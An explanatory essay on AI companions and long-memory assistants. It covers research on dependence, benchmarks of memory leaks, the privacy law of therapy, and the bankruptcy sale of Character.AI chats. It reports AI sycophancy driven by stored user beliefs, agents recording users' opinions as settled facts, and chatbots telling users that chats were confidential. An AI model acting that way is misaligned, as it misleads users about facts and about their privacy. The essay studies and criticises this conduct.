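Month-long experiments provide little evidence about slow changes. Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland looked at a longer period, studying the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 active users for a year before and a year after they first mentioned Replika. They compared these posts with those of similar users over the same period. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Replika users wrote more about their relationships afterwards, and their posts contained more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

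*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), the underlying paper, calls such comparisons quasi-experiments. The general idea is to subtract the change in one group from the change in another. Suppose 5% of each group's posts show signs of loneliness at first, and this later rises to 8% among Replika users and 6% among the others. The estimated effect is the 3-point rise among Replika users minus the 1-point rise among the others, or 2 points. Subtracting removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups and of anything that affected everybody, such as a pandemic.

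The subtraction can't remove the effect of a shock that hits one group just as it starts using the app. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Two people may write similar posts for a year until one is widowed, downloads Replika and writes sadder posts. The estimated effect of the app would then include the effect of the grief. Aalto University describes the work as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of AI companions. Its two-year span makes it valuable, but its causal claim deserves less confidence than a randomised result.

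The interviews also showed how an app could replace human contact. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that a companion's unfailing support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", which take effort and can go wrong, so people stop reaching out. But some people used the chatbot to prepare for human contact, rehearsing difficult conversations before having them with a supervisor at work, much as a client might in therapy.

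*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* cites other evidence of benefit, including users' reports of less loneliness, greater wellbeing and fewer suicidal thoughts. It also cites causal evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, as the title of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) states. This needn't conflict with the experiments that found no lasting gain. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing a person's circumstances, and that relief may matter a great deal to someone in a very bad state.

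### Can software recognise dependence?

The content of conversations may be a better guide to dependence than the amount of use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emotional reliance from overreliance, which is compulsive or exclusive, or erodes a person's autonomy. It lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and lists harms separately. Keeping the lists separate allows for people who rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed.

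They applied the lists to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after setting aside those that were purely storytelling. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours. The researchers could connect harm to the chatbot in 12 histories, or about 11%.

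The 63% is less worrying than it sounds. The most common behaviours were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a real companion, and one user was counted as doing the latter for asking about its life as a spy. The behaviours closest to the clinical idea of dependence were rare. Five users said something suggesting that they no longer needed to talk to other people, and one showed a compulsion to return. But these behaviours are hard to detect from conversations, since people rarely mention that they have stopped calling their friends. Many of the histories were also short, with a median of 47 messages counting both sides, so they provide little evidence about long use.

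Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could spot the behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard, which combined the share of real cases it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Detection failed completely on the other two, the rare behaviours just mentioned. The test sets contained one real case for every four other messages, far more than in real conversations, and the researchers warn that the results don't carry over directly to those conversations.

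Claims that the AI alone can meet the user's needs are rare, appearing 16 times in 12,726 user messages. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these claims and wrongly flags 2% of other messages. It would do well on a test set with 20 real cases and 80 others, flagging 18 correctly and one or two wrongly. In the full collection, however, it would flag about 14 correctly and 254 wrongly, so roughly 95% of its warnings would be mistaken. A company that acted on every warning would mostly interrupt people who were fine.

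### What an assistant could watch for and do

Memory is suspected of causing dependence, but it may also help an assistant notice it. An assistant without memory can't tell whether a user is asking a question for the first time or the hundredth. A long-memory assistant could notice that in March a user wanted comments on her messages to her manager, and that by September she won't send anyone a message without its approval. It could also notice that she no longer mentions two friends she used to talk about, though she may still see them.

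Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and combine, and matching the response to the behaviour. If a user keeps handing over personal decisions, the assistant can ask for the user's own view before giving one, or set out several possibilities. If a user starts to treat it as their only source of support, it can encourage them to seek other sources. It might ask the manager, "What would you send if I weren't here?" This resembles what the therapist did about the messages to the sister, and it does little harm if the assistant has misread the situation. If she replies that she is busy and just wants the message checked, the assistant should check it. Whether an assistant may ever limit use against her wishes is a harder question about autonomy.

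Even kind suggestions can hurt. In one of the donated histories, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The assistant should find out what help a person can get before recommending it, and keep talking to them in the meantime. Turning cold or cutting them off would repeat the mistake of the clinics that cancel appointments over emails.

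The company has more to do than the assistant. It can choose how warm the assistant is, and judge each version by how people rate it after a month and whether it is still doing them good, not by first impressions. It could also invite heavy users to take a week off and ask how they got on. Someone who managed well and saw more of their friends would learn something they couldn't learn from a detector. People who felt worse might be dependent or might have lost something useful, so the company would have to ask which.

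Monitoring for dependence intrudes on users' privacy, because software has to read their most intimate conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could keep the results as a lasting profile or use them to increase engagement. A note that a user "becomes distressed when the assistant seems distant" would be as useful for selling a subscription as for protecting that user. The company should therefore tell users about the monitoring, keep as little as possible and bar its marketing staff from the results. Nguyen and colleagues also want stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and they reject drastic action based on a detector alone.

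Swan and colleagues worry that the spread of psychiatric language leads people to treat ordinary distress as a disorder and to seek treatment when social activities or work would do them more good. People could easily make the same mistake about heavy use of an assistant. A blind student may use one all day to read documents, and a night nurse may talk to one at four in the morning because everyone else is asleep. A widower who talks to his assistant every evening may be dependent on it if he has given up his choir and no longer feels any better after the conversations. But the assistant has no reason to treat his habit as a symptom if he still goes to choir and enjoys their talks.

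## What should an assistant remember, forget and bring up?

An assistant can ask a widower about his choir only if it saved a note when he mentioned it. Its notes may also include a remark he regrets or a quarrel he settled months ago. Therapists face the same decisions about what to write down, how long to keep it and when to mention it again. Their professional bodies give detailed guidance on keeping records, but largely leave therapists to judge when to bring something up.

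### What therapists write down

The American Psychological Association's *Record Keeping Guidelines* (2007) advise psychologists to record only information relevant to the service they provide. A typical file holds the client's reason for coming, proof of consent, a treatment plan, and the date and type of each session. It may also mention risks such as suicidal thoughts. The file lets a psychologist check whether treatment is working, and lets a colleague take over if the psychologist falls ill. It also serves the psychologist, who can use it to answer a complaint.

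Psychologists decide how much detail to include in a client's record. A full record makes patterns easier to spot, but some clients ask for a sparse one to protect their privacy. The association acknowledged that it had little research to draw on when it wrote its guidelines, and relied mainly on existing policy, law and professional consensus. It set the guidelines to expire in 2017 and told psychologists to check after that whether the guidelines still applied.

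Therapists also write down hunches, such as "Angry with me today, or with her sister?" If a therapist keeps these psychotherapy notes apart from the rest of the file, HIPAA, the American health privacy law, generally requires colleagues to get the client's authorisation before reading them. Clients can usually read the main file and ask for corrections, but HIPAA gives them no right to see the separate notes. The New Zealand Psychologists Board (2026) similarly leaves supervision notes out of its record-keeping guidelines, though psychologists may record in a client's file what they did after discussing the case.

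An assistant's guesses about a user resemble these private notes, but there is less reason to hide them. A therapist needs somewhere to write down a half-formed idea and think about it before acting. An assistant's guess that a user is short of money can go straight into its next reply, and a user who can't see the guess can't correct it.

Many American laws forbid psychologists from changing or removing existing entries in client records, and the association recommends labeling anything added later. This preserves evidence for courts and licensing boards. An assistant's memory is rarely needed as evidence, so the user should be able to delete a mistake entirely.

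Where no law sets a different period, the American Psychological Association suggests keeping full records for seven years after the last session with an adult. The College of Psychologists of British Columbia's *Record Keeping Checklist* (2024) uses the same period, but for children it counts the seven years from when they come of age. An old record may help with a later diagnosis, but it may also embarrass an adult with something they did at fifteen. The seven-year period comes from law and professional custom, not from evidence about when a memory stops being useful, so an assistant has no reason to copy it.

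The association's advice on context is much more useful for assistants. It gives the example of a client who has been violent only during a psychotic episode. A file that said only "violent" would make the client look dangerous all the time. An assistant should likewise store "March 2026: said he hated his job after a twelve-hour shift" rather than "hates his job".

### Advice that comes too early or too late

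Even with good notes, a therapist has to judge when a client is ready to talk about what's in them. Min and colleagues tested how well an assistant judges this after a user's mental health crisis. They paired each of the 22 donated chat histories described earlier with every combination of six everyday tones, six tones for health topics and two levels of health knowledge, which made 1,584 simulated users. One AI model, Qwen 3-8B, played the users, and another, Gemma 4-31B, played an assistant with long-term memory.

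Each simulation ran for 60 sessions. In two of the three versions, the user told the assistant about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute anxiety halfway through. The user never mentioned the crisis again in one of these versions and returned to it one to three times in the other. The third version was a control with no crisis. With three types of crisis and three versions, the 1,584 personas produced 14,256 simulations.

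The researchers worked with three mental health professionals on a framework for judging the assistant's advice. It sorts users into four states: in crisis, settling, open to next steps, and rebuilding a routine. It also separates advice for getting through the moment from advice for setting up further support and advice for sustaining long-term change. Advice is premature when it asks for more than the user is ready for, as when the assistant recommends a course of therapy during a panic attack. It lags when a user who wants to prevent the next attack gets another breathing exercise. Advice the user has asked for doesn't count as mistimed.

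After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same conversations, matched for the kind of topic and the user's state. The rate over whole crisis episodes was higher, at 20.8% when the user never returned to the crisis and 14.9% when they did. Among users who returned to it, the rate was highest for those who became distressed again and then withdrew (18.4%), and lower for those who were recovering steadily (10.1%). After anxiety crises, the assistant also tended to keep treating users as if they were in crisis when they were ready to move on.

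Omissions were more common than bad advice. Only 1.8% of sessions contained something the clinicians considered unproductive, such as playing down the risks of self-harm. But when the user did not revisit the crisis, 82.7% of sessions in the anxiety simulations lacked support that the clinicians expected, compared with 66.8% when the user did. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 59.3% and 30.8%. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps. A safety test for harmful replies alone would not have detected these omissions.

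A therapist would probably ask once at the next session, and an assistant could reasonably do the same, then drop the subject if the user doesn't want to discuss it. Someone who goes back to planning meals may be avoiding the subject or may feel better. Min and colleagues point out that a check-in might prevent a relapse or be an unwanted reminder, and they do not recommend more intervention by default.

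The simulations have serious limits. They cover 22 donors' lives and can't show whether anybody would have felt better or been safer. An AI model did the labelling, and human annotators agreed with only about 70% of its labels for users' progress and for types of advice. The simulations tested only Gemma. In a separate trial with one persona, Gemma made 13 recommendations where ChatGPT 5.4-mini made 56, so another product might behave differently. The assistant had memory in every version, so the results can't show whether memory made its timing better or worse.

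### Memories that turn up in the wrong answer

An assistant can also use a memory badly in an ordinary conversation. Suppose its notes record that a user struggled with maths at school, and the user asks what a blood pressure reading means. If the assistant begins by reassuring them about their maths, it is bringing the memory into an unrelated topic.

PersistBench, the test set by Pulipaka and colleagues, includes 200 cases designed to catch such leaks. Another 200 test whether a stored belief makes the model sycophantic. For example, a model that has stored a user's belief that renting is a waste of money might favour buying when the user asks for a neutral comparison of renting and buying. In a further 100 cases, the model needs a memory to answer well, so it can't succeed on the whole set just by ignoring its memories.

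The researchers tested 18 models. The median failure rate was 53% for leaks and 97% for sycophancy, compared with 16.5% for failing to use a helpful memory. Leak rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3. In the worst leaks, models brought memories of education and formative experiences into answers to questions about health.

These rates don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary conversations, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three tries at every leak and sycophancy case and counted the case as a failure if any answer was bad. If each try had the same independent chance *p* of going wrong, the failure rate would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³. A 22% chance per try would produce the 53% rate for leaks. The 97% rate for sycophancy would still require about 69% per try, so sycophancy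 is a serious problem even on this more generous reading. Companies have released newer models since, but the memories clearly contributed to the failures in the models tested. Swapping in memories from unrelated cases reduced leaks by a factor of two to twelve, and switching memory off greatly reduced sycophancy.

Filtering memories can reduce leaks and sycophancy, but it also makes the assistant miss more helpful memories. Software can measure how similar each memory is to the question and leave out those below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut leaks from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which makes the memory almost useless. Letting another AI model choose the memories cut leaks from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. That method barely reduced sycophancy,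 probably because an opinion about renting is relevant to a question about renting. The assistant has to recognise the opinion as the user's and still give an honest comparison.

### When an opinion becomes a fact

Pulipaka and colleagues supplied the memories in advance, whereas *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what personal agents choose to save. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as a preference. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

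The researchers ran the tasks on 16 models and two agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. They erased the first conversation before starting the second, so only the agent's notes could carry the claim over. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% when it hadn't. The newest models relied on it less often, but their rate still rose from 16.8% to 40.8% when the claim had been saved.

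In 38.8% of runs, agents also saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a settled fact or a standing rule. In 25%, they left out that the claim came from the user. The psychologists' guidelines warn about this loss of context, which here happened as soon as the agent wrote the note.

Part of the gap between 68.1% and 35.6% may exist because agents save claims they already find convincing. However, the gap was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task. They also tested a strong instruction against saving such claims on one model, MiniMax-M3. In one framework, the instruction reduced failures from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same rate as in runs where the agent had saved nothing.

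In the same framework, when follow-up questions stayed on the original topic, taking the claim back in conversation lowered failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered them to 30.3%. An assistant that apologises for a mistake should therefore also change its notes. But about three-quarters of the saved claims remained after two rounds of such requests, so users need a delete button that doesn't depend on the model.

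### Do people want their memories used?

An accurate and relevant memory can still be unwelcome. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had notes about the person for only one of them. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, with no preference in the rest. When it was encouraged to use personal details whenever possible, 34.6% of comparisons favored the answer with memory and 49.3% favored the one without.

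These figures show that a more personal answer isn't always better, but they don't describe everyday answers, because the researchers chose pairs in which memory made a substantial difference. AI judges' preferences differed from people's. On comparisons where people had a clear preference, one judge chose the answer with memory 67.2% of the time, while people chose it 45% of the time. A company that trained its assistant on such a judge's choices would teach it to bring up the past more often than users want.

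The researchers then built a model to predict people's choices. It compares the two answers on about a dozen features, such as their length, how relevant the memories are and whether an answer assumes too much about the person. If **x** is the list of differences, the predicted chance that the person prefers the answer with memory is σ(*b* + **w**·**x**). The weights **w** set how much each feature counts, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted *b* and **w** to some people's choices and tested the model on other people's.

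The model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly, whereas always guessing "without memory" would have been right 55% of the time. That is a good result, because when people repeated their own strong judgements three days later, they picked the same side only 73.9% of the time. But the test used just 291 comparisons, and the two features with the largest weights were headings and length, which have little to do with tact. More importantly, the researchers told participants to leave out sensitive information. The model may learn when someone wants a reminder of their job or their taste in films, but the data give it no evidence about when they want a reminder of a miscarriage. A predicted preference is also not permission to keep the information.

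### Fading memory and exact recall

Between sessions, a therapist forgets the details of a client's old quarrel but remembers roughly what it was about and how the client has changed since. Forgetting can be kind to the client, who doesn't have to answer for the exact words they used three years ago. It can also hurt, as when a therapist forgets the name of a client's dead brother. Therapists keep notes partly because they know they will forget.

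An assistant's notes don't fade this way. The model sees a note from 2023 word for word, just as it sees one from yesterday. But the note may be a poor summary of what the user said, so the assistant can repeat the same error for years.

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, saw both kinds of failure when 19 adults used an emotional-support agent for two weeks. The agent kept a running summary of at most 150 words. One participant was pleased that it remembered a new routine of going to a café after work and recognised this as a good change. But twelve said it forgot things, and one found that it treated an event from three days earlier as current. Nine said their corrections didn't last, or that they eventually stopped making them. The participants were few and young, and none was receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong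 than of how often it does.

Jewell, McAlister and colleagues (2026), in *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, propose rules that would help. They want software to date every event, give less weight to older, less relevant ones, and periodically check stable facts, such as where somebody works. It should treat a pattern, such as withdrawing from friends when criticised, as provisional until the pattern recurs over several sessions and has more than one source of evidence. If a later session contradicts the pattern, the software should start to retire it. Some of the researchers work for Yuna Health, whose product is their example, and they have not yet tested whether the rules improve care. But the rule about contradictions would give users a chance to change, as fading human memory does by accident.

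A simple way for an assistant to imitate fading is to multiply a note's relevance by 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the note's age and *h* is the time it takes to lose half its weight. If *h* is three months, a quarrel with a manager counts for half as much after three months and a sixteenth as much after a year. But no single value of *h* suits every note, because some facts matter just as much after ten years.

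### An overdose, an affair and a nut allergy

Suppose a woman is using her AI assistant to plan a dinner for colleagues. She mentions that she has a nut allergy and that one guest, Daniel, is having an affair with another guest. Later that evening, she tells the assistant that she once took an overdose.

The assistant should store the allergy if she has allowed it to keep health information, and ask her permission if she hasn't. She should be able to see the note, and any role that deals with food, medicines or travel should be able to use it. The note shouldn't expire automatically, because forgetting the allergy could kill her, but the assistant can check every year or so that it is still correct. The assistant should mention the allergy unprompted whenever she asks for a recipe or a restaurant, but not when it is helping with her spreadsheets.

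Knowing about the affair helps the assistant plan seating for one evening. After that, the assistant has no good reason to remember it, and Daniel never agreed to be recorded in anyone's notes. If she keeps asking how to handle the situation, the assistant could store "feels caught between two colleagues", without names, and delete it three months after she last brings it up. Only she should be able to see that note, and the assistant should use it only in conversations about work. She may choose to save the full story, as she could in a diary, but the assistant shouldn't save it on its own initiative. It should also never bring up the affair unprompted, because she might be sharing her screen with Daniel.

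The overdose is the hardest disclosure to decide about. She hasn't said whether it was a suicide attempt, an accident or a mistake with medication, so the assistant mustn't write "suicidal". It should respond to what she has said before considering whether to store it. When she is calmer, it can ask whether she wants it to remember the overdose, and explain why it would. If she agrees, the note might read "February 2026: mentioned a past overdose, circumstances not given". She should be able to read and delete the note, and the assistant should use it only in conversations about her health, medicines or distress. Her shopping and work roles should never have access to it. After a year, the assistant could include the note in a routine review of everything it has stored and ask her what to keep, so that it doesn't single out the overdose.

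The assistant doesn't have to mention the overdose just because it has a note of it. If she writes at two in the morning that she can't see the point of anything, the assistant can take the message more seriously because of the overdose and ask directly whether she is thinking of harming herself, without first reciting her history. If she asks how to combine a new painkiller with her other tablets, it can give careful safety advice without assuming she plans to harm herself. It should raise the overdose only when doing so would change the help she needs and she hasn't already mentioned it. Even then, it should present the overdose as something she once said, which she is free to correct. It should never bring it up on an anniversary or to show how well it knows her.

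She may prefer the assistant to forget. A past suicide attempt raises the risk of another, so deleting the note could remove a warning sign that would help the assistant interpret an ambiguous message. But if the assistant keeps the note against her wishes, she might stop confiding in it, or find it treating every bad day as a relapse long after she has recovered. A therapist usually has to keep the record for years even if the client regrets the disclosure, but also has a duty of care and training in assessing risk. The assistant has neither, so it should briefly tell her what it would lose, then delete the note if she still wants that. It can still respond to any sign of danger in what she writes afterward.

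## Who else may learn what a user has confided?

Suppose the woman who once took an overdose lets her assistant keep a note about it. She may still not want her employer, an opposing lawyer or the next owner of the assistant company to read it. If she had told a therapist, several protections would limit who could find out, but most of them don't cover an assistant.

### Confidentiality, privacy law and privilege

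People often confuse confidentiality, privacy law and privilege, which restrain different people. Suppose a driver tells his therapist that he was looking at his phone when he hit a cyclist. If the therapist repeats this at a dinner party, she breaches confidentiality, her professional duty not to pass on what a client has disclosed. If her clinic gives his file to a marketing firm, it breaks privacy law. If the cyclist's lawyer demands the therapist's notes in a lawsuit, the driver needs privilege, a legal right to keep certain communications out of court.

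Standard 4.01 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code makes protecting confidential information a primary obligation, whatever the medium. Under Standard 4.05, psychologists may disclose this information with the client's consent. Without consent, they may disclose it only where the law requires it, or allows it for a valid purpose such as consulting a colleague or protecting someone from harm. Standard 4.02 requires psychologists to explain these limits at the outset where feasible, and again if circumstances change. A client should therefore know the exceptions before confiding in a therapist.

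The health privacy law HIPAA covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors who handle their data. A clinic can share an ordinary file for treatment, payment and administration without asking the client each time. Psychotherapy notes kept separate from that file have stricter protection, but the therapist can still use them to treat the client or to defend against a lawsuit the client brings. Diagnoses, prescriptions and session times don't count as psychotherapy notes, even if the therapist writes them on the same page.

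HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information, so it generally doesn't cover what a person types into an assistant sold to the public, even though it covers the same words typed into a clinic's website. The Federal Trade Commission can still pursue a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states have broader privacy laws. For example, Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a person's authorisation before a company sells their health data, even if HIPAA doesn't apply to the company.

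### Why American courts protect therapy

In 1991, Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen while responding to a reported fight. She then had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a clinical social worker. Allen's estate sued and asked for Beyer's notes. When Redmond and Beyer refused to hand them over, the trial judge told jurors they could assume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and the jury awarded the estate $545,000.

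In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 7–2 to recognize a privilege protecting confidential conversations between therapists and clients from forced disclosure in federal court. Courts are normally entitled to everyone's evidence, so a privilege has to serve a public good that outweighs the loss. Justice John Paul Stevens argued for the majority that therapy depends on clients speaking freely, that fear of disclosure may stop them, and that the public benefits from citizens' mental health. He thought courts would lose little evidence, because without a privilege many clients would never say the damaging things.

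The U.S. Supreme Court extended the privilege to social workers because the same reasons applied to them. It also refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence in each case, because then nobody could predict whether a conversation would stay private.

Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people had long taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom has a privilege. H2O's *Excerpt from Jaffee v. Redmond* (2026), a reading for law students, recommends the dissent for exposing questionable assumptions behind privileges in general. Stevens did rely more on professional opinion and common sense than on data showing that patients disclose less without a privilege.

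His reasoning also has a limit that matters for assistants. In Psychiatric News' *Too Early to Judge Impact Of Precedent-Setting Ruling*, law professor Melissa Nelson argues that talk therapy needs confidentiality but medication works without it. Likewise, confidentiality might help a user talk about panic attacks, but it won't help an assistant fix a spreadsheet.

Clients can also lose the privilege by voluntarily disclosing the communication to a third party or by failing to object when the therapist testifies, according to *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, a chapter on evidence law. If the driver pastes an account of his session into an assistant, the cyclist's lawyer could argue that he has waived the privilege.

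### When a therapist has to protect someone else

In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name Tatiana Tarasoff, but Moore could easily have identified her. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her, and Moore's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her that October.

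Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's Supreme Court created a duty to protect. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a client poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

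California's legislature later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states differ on when therapists must or may act. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court refused to create a duty to warn, while Washington's highest court decided in 2016 that the duty could extend to victims the client had never named.

Warning a victim doesn't necessarily end the privilege, so a therapist who had to warn someone about a patient's threat might still be unable to repeat it at trial. Some federal courts let therapists testify about a dangerous patient's threats, but others reason that a duty to warn isn't permission to testify.

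### Do these laws save lives?

Justice William Clark argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent that a duty to warn could increase violence by driving dangerous people away from treatment. Suppose ten clients will each kill somebody unless a therapist intervenes. With full confidentiality, all ten disclose their plans and therapy stops five of them. With a duty to warn, therapy and warnings together stop 80% of those who disclose, but some clients stay silent and kill somebody. On average, there are 3.6 deaths if two stay silent and 5.2 if four do, compared with five under full confidentiality. In this example, the duty saves lives only if fewer than three in eight clients stop disclosing.

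The economist Griffin Edwards looked for this effect in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), using differences in when states adopted such laws. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. As with the study of Replika users' Reddit posts, another change at the same time, such as different policing, could explain part of the increase. The estimate is also surprisingly large. In a state with 400 homicides a year, it means 20 extra deaths, all because of changes in what potential killers tell therapists or because therapists avoid treating them.

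Binder and McNiel (1996) interviewed trainee psychiatrists, many of whom had issued warnings. Most of those who had done so thought the warning had little effect or a good effect on their relationship with the patient. But trainees can't report on patients who never came or never mentioned their plans. The evidence gives lawmakers a reason to keep the duty to warn narrow, but it doesn't show that abolishing the duty would save lives.

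### What protects a conversation with an assistant?

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that society might need an "AI privilege" and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The next month he told the podcaster Theo Von that people use ChatGPT as a therapist, and that a court could force the company to hand over their conversations.

The New York Times had already sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order exempted some business customers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but the court then required it to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that requirement in January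 2026.

The people in those 20 million chats had no part in a dispute about newspaper articles. Removing their names helps protect them, but perhaps not enough. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who points out that detailed chats over several months can identify a person without a name. A long-memory assistant collects the same kind of detail.

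In February 2026, two courts considered whether a person's AI chats about their own legal case were protected. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York let prosecutors use documents that a fraud defendant had produced with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, that Anthropic's terms didn't support an expectation of confidentiality, and that no lawyer had directed the work. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself. That judge relied on a separate rule that protects work prepared for litigation. A person can lose this protection by giving the work to an opponent, but not simply by using software.

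Neither case was about emotional confidences, so neither settles whether a user could keep a conversation about an overdose out of court. *Heppner* still suggests that this would be hard. A user's claim that chats were confidential is weaker if the company's terms reserve the right to read and disclose them.

### When the company reads a threat

Companies also read some conversations without a court order. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that when its software detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may report it to the police. OpenAI said at the time that it was not reporting cases of self-harm.

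In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over messages involving gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the person behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account, and said it would have referred the first account to the police under the rules it has since adopted.

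We can't know whether a call in June would have prevented the attack, and a therapist might also have judged the danger too vague to report. But a worried therapist can ask more questions and arrange to see the client again the next day. A company that bans an account without alerting anyone who could help gives up its own chance to watch for further signs of danger.

But reporting every suspicious message would be much worse. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users and one in a million is planning an attack. Software that catches 90% of the 500 planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else will flag 450 people correctly and about 50,000 wrongly. Reporting them all would send police to the homes of many harmless people, such as crime novelists. Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes, but only by reading the private conversations of the 50,000 people wrongly flagged.

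A narrow version of the duty to protect seems reasonable for an assistant's maker. It would apply when trained reviewers find a serious threat against an identifiable person or place, but not when they find only old crimes or violent fantasies. The company should also follow Standard 4.02 and explain this exception to confidentiality before people start to confide, where they will see it.

### Character.AI's chats go up for auction

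A company's bankruptcy may affect who learns what its users have confided. The company behind Character.AI, a companion app, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's records included private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Some of the app's chatbots presented themselves as psychologists and doctors.

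Users had reason to expect secrecy. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that when consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". Smalley reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted a chatbot calling itself a "safe, confidential space". But Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The company had updated that policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

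A user who asks a chatbot whether a conversation is private and gets a clear yes has little reason to check the written policy, though the company might argue that only the policy counts. A psychologist who made the same promise and left out the exceptions would fall short of Standard 4.02.

The court ordered the appointment of an independent consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's justice department (Ally Nguyen, 2026). The states had also set nine conditions for a sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's draft contract, filed in early November, included none of them.

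On 14 November, the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before. The bidder offered $10 million, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The company asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required the company to name the backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

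Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the signed contract called for a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI also made statements in the contract about users' consent and its handling of minors, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments covering the period after the sale.

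On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. More than 21 million American accounts were for sale, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out the objections. The buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the data. The company linked each chat to a profile and an internet address, and to a risk score if it had flagged the user. That score may have begun as a safety measure, but the buyer could use it for any purpose.

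The states wanted the court to reject the bidder and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. Jones went further and argued for a pause, because the company might never have had the right to collect some of the data or train its models on it.

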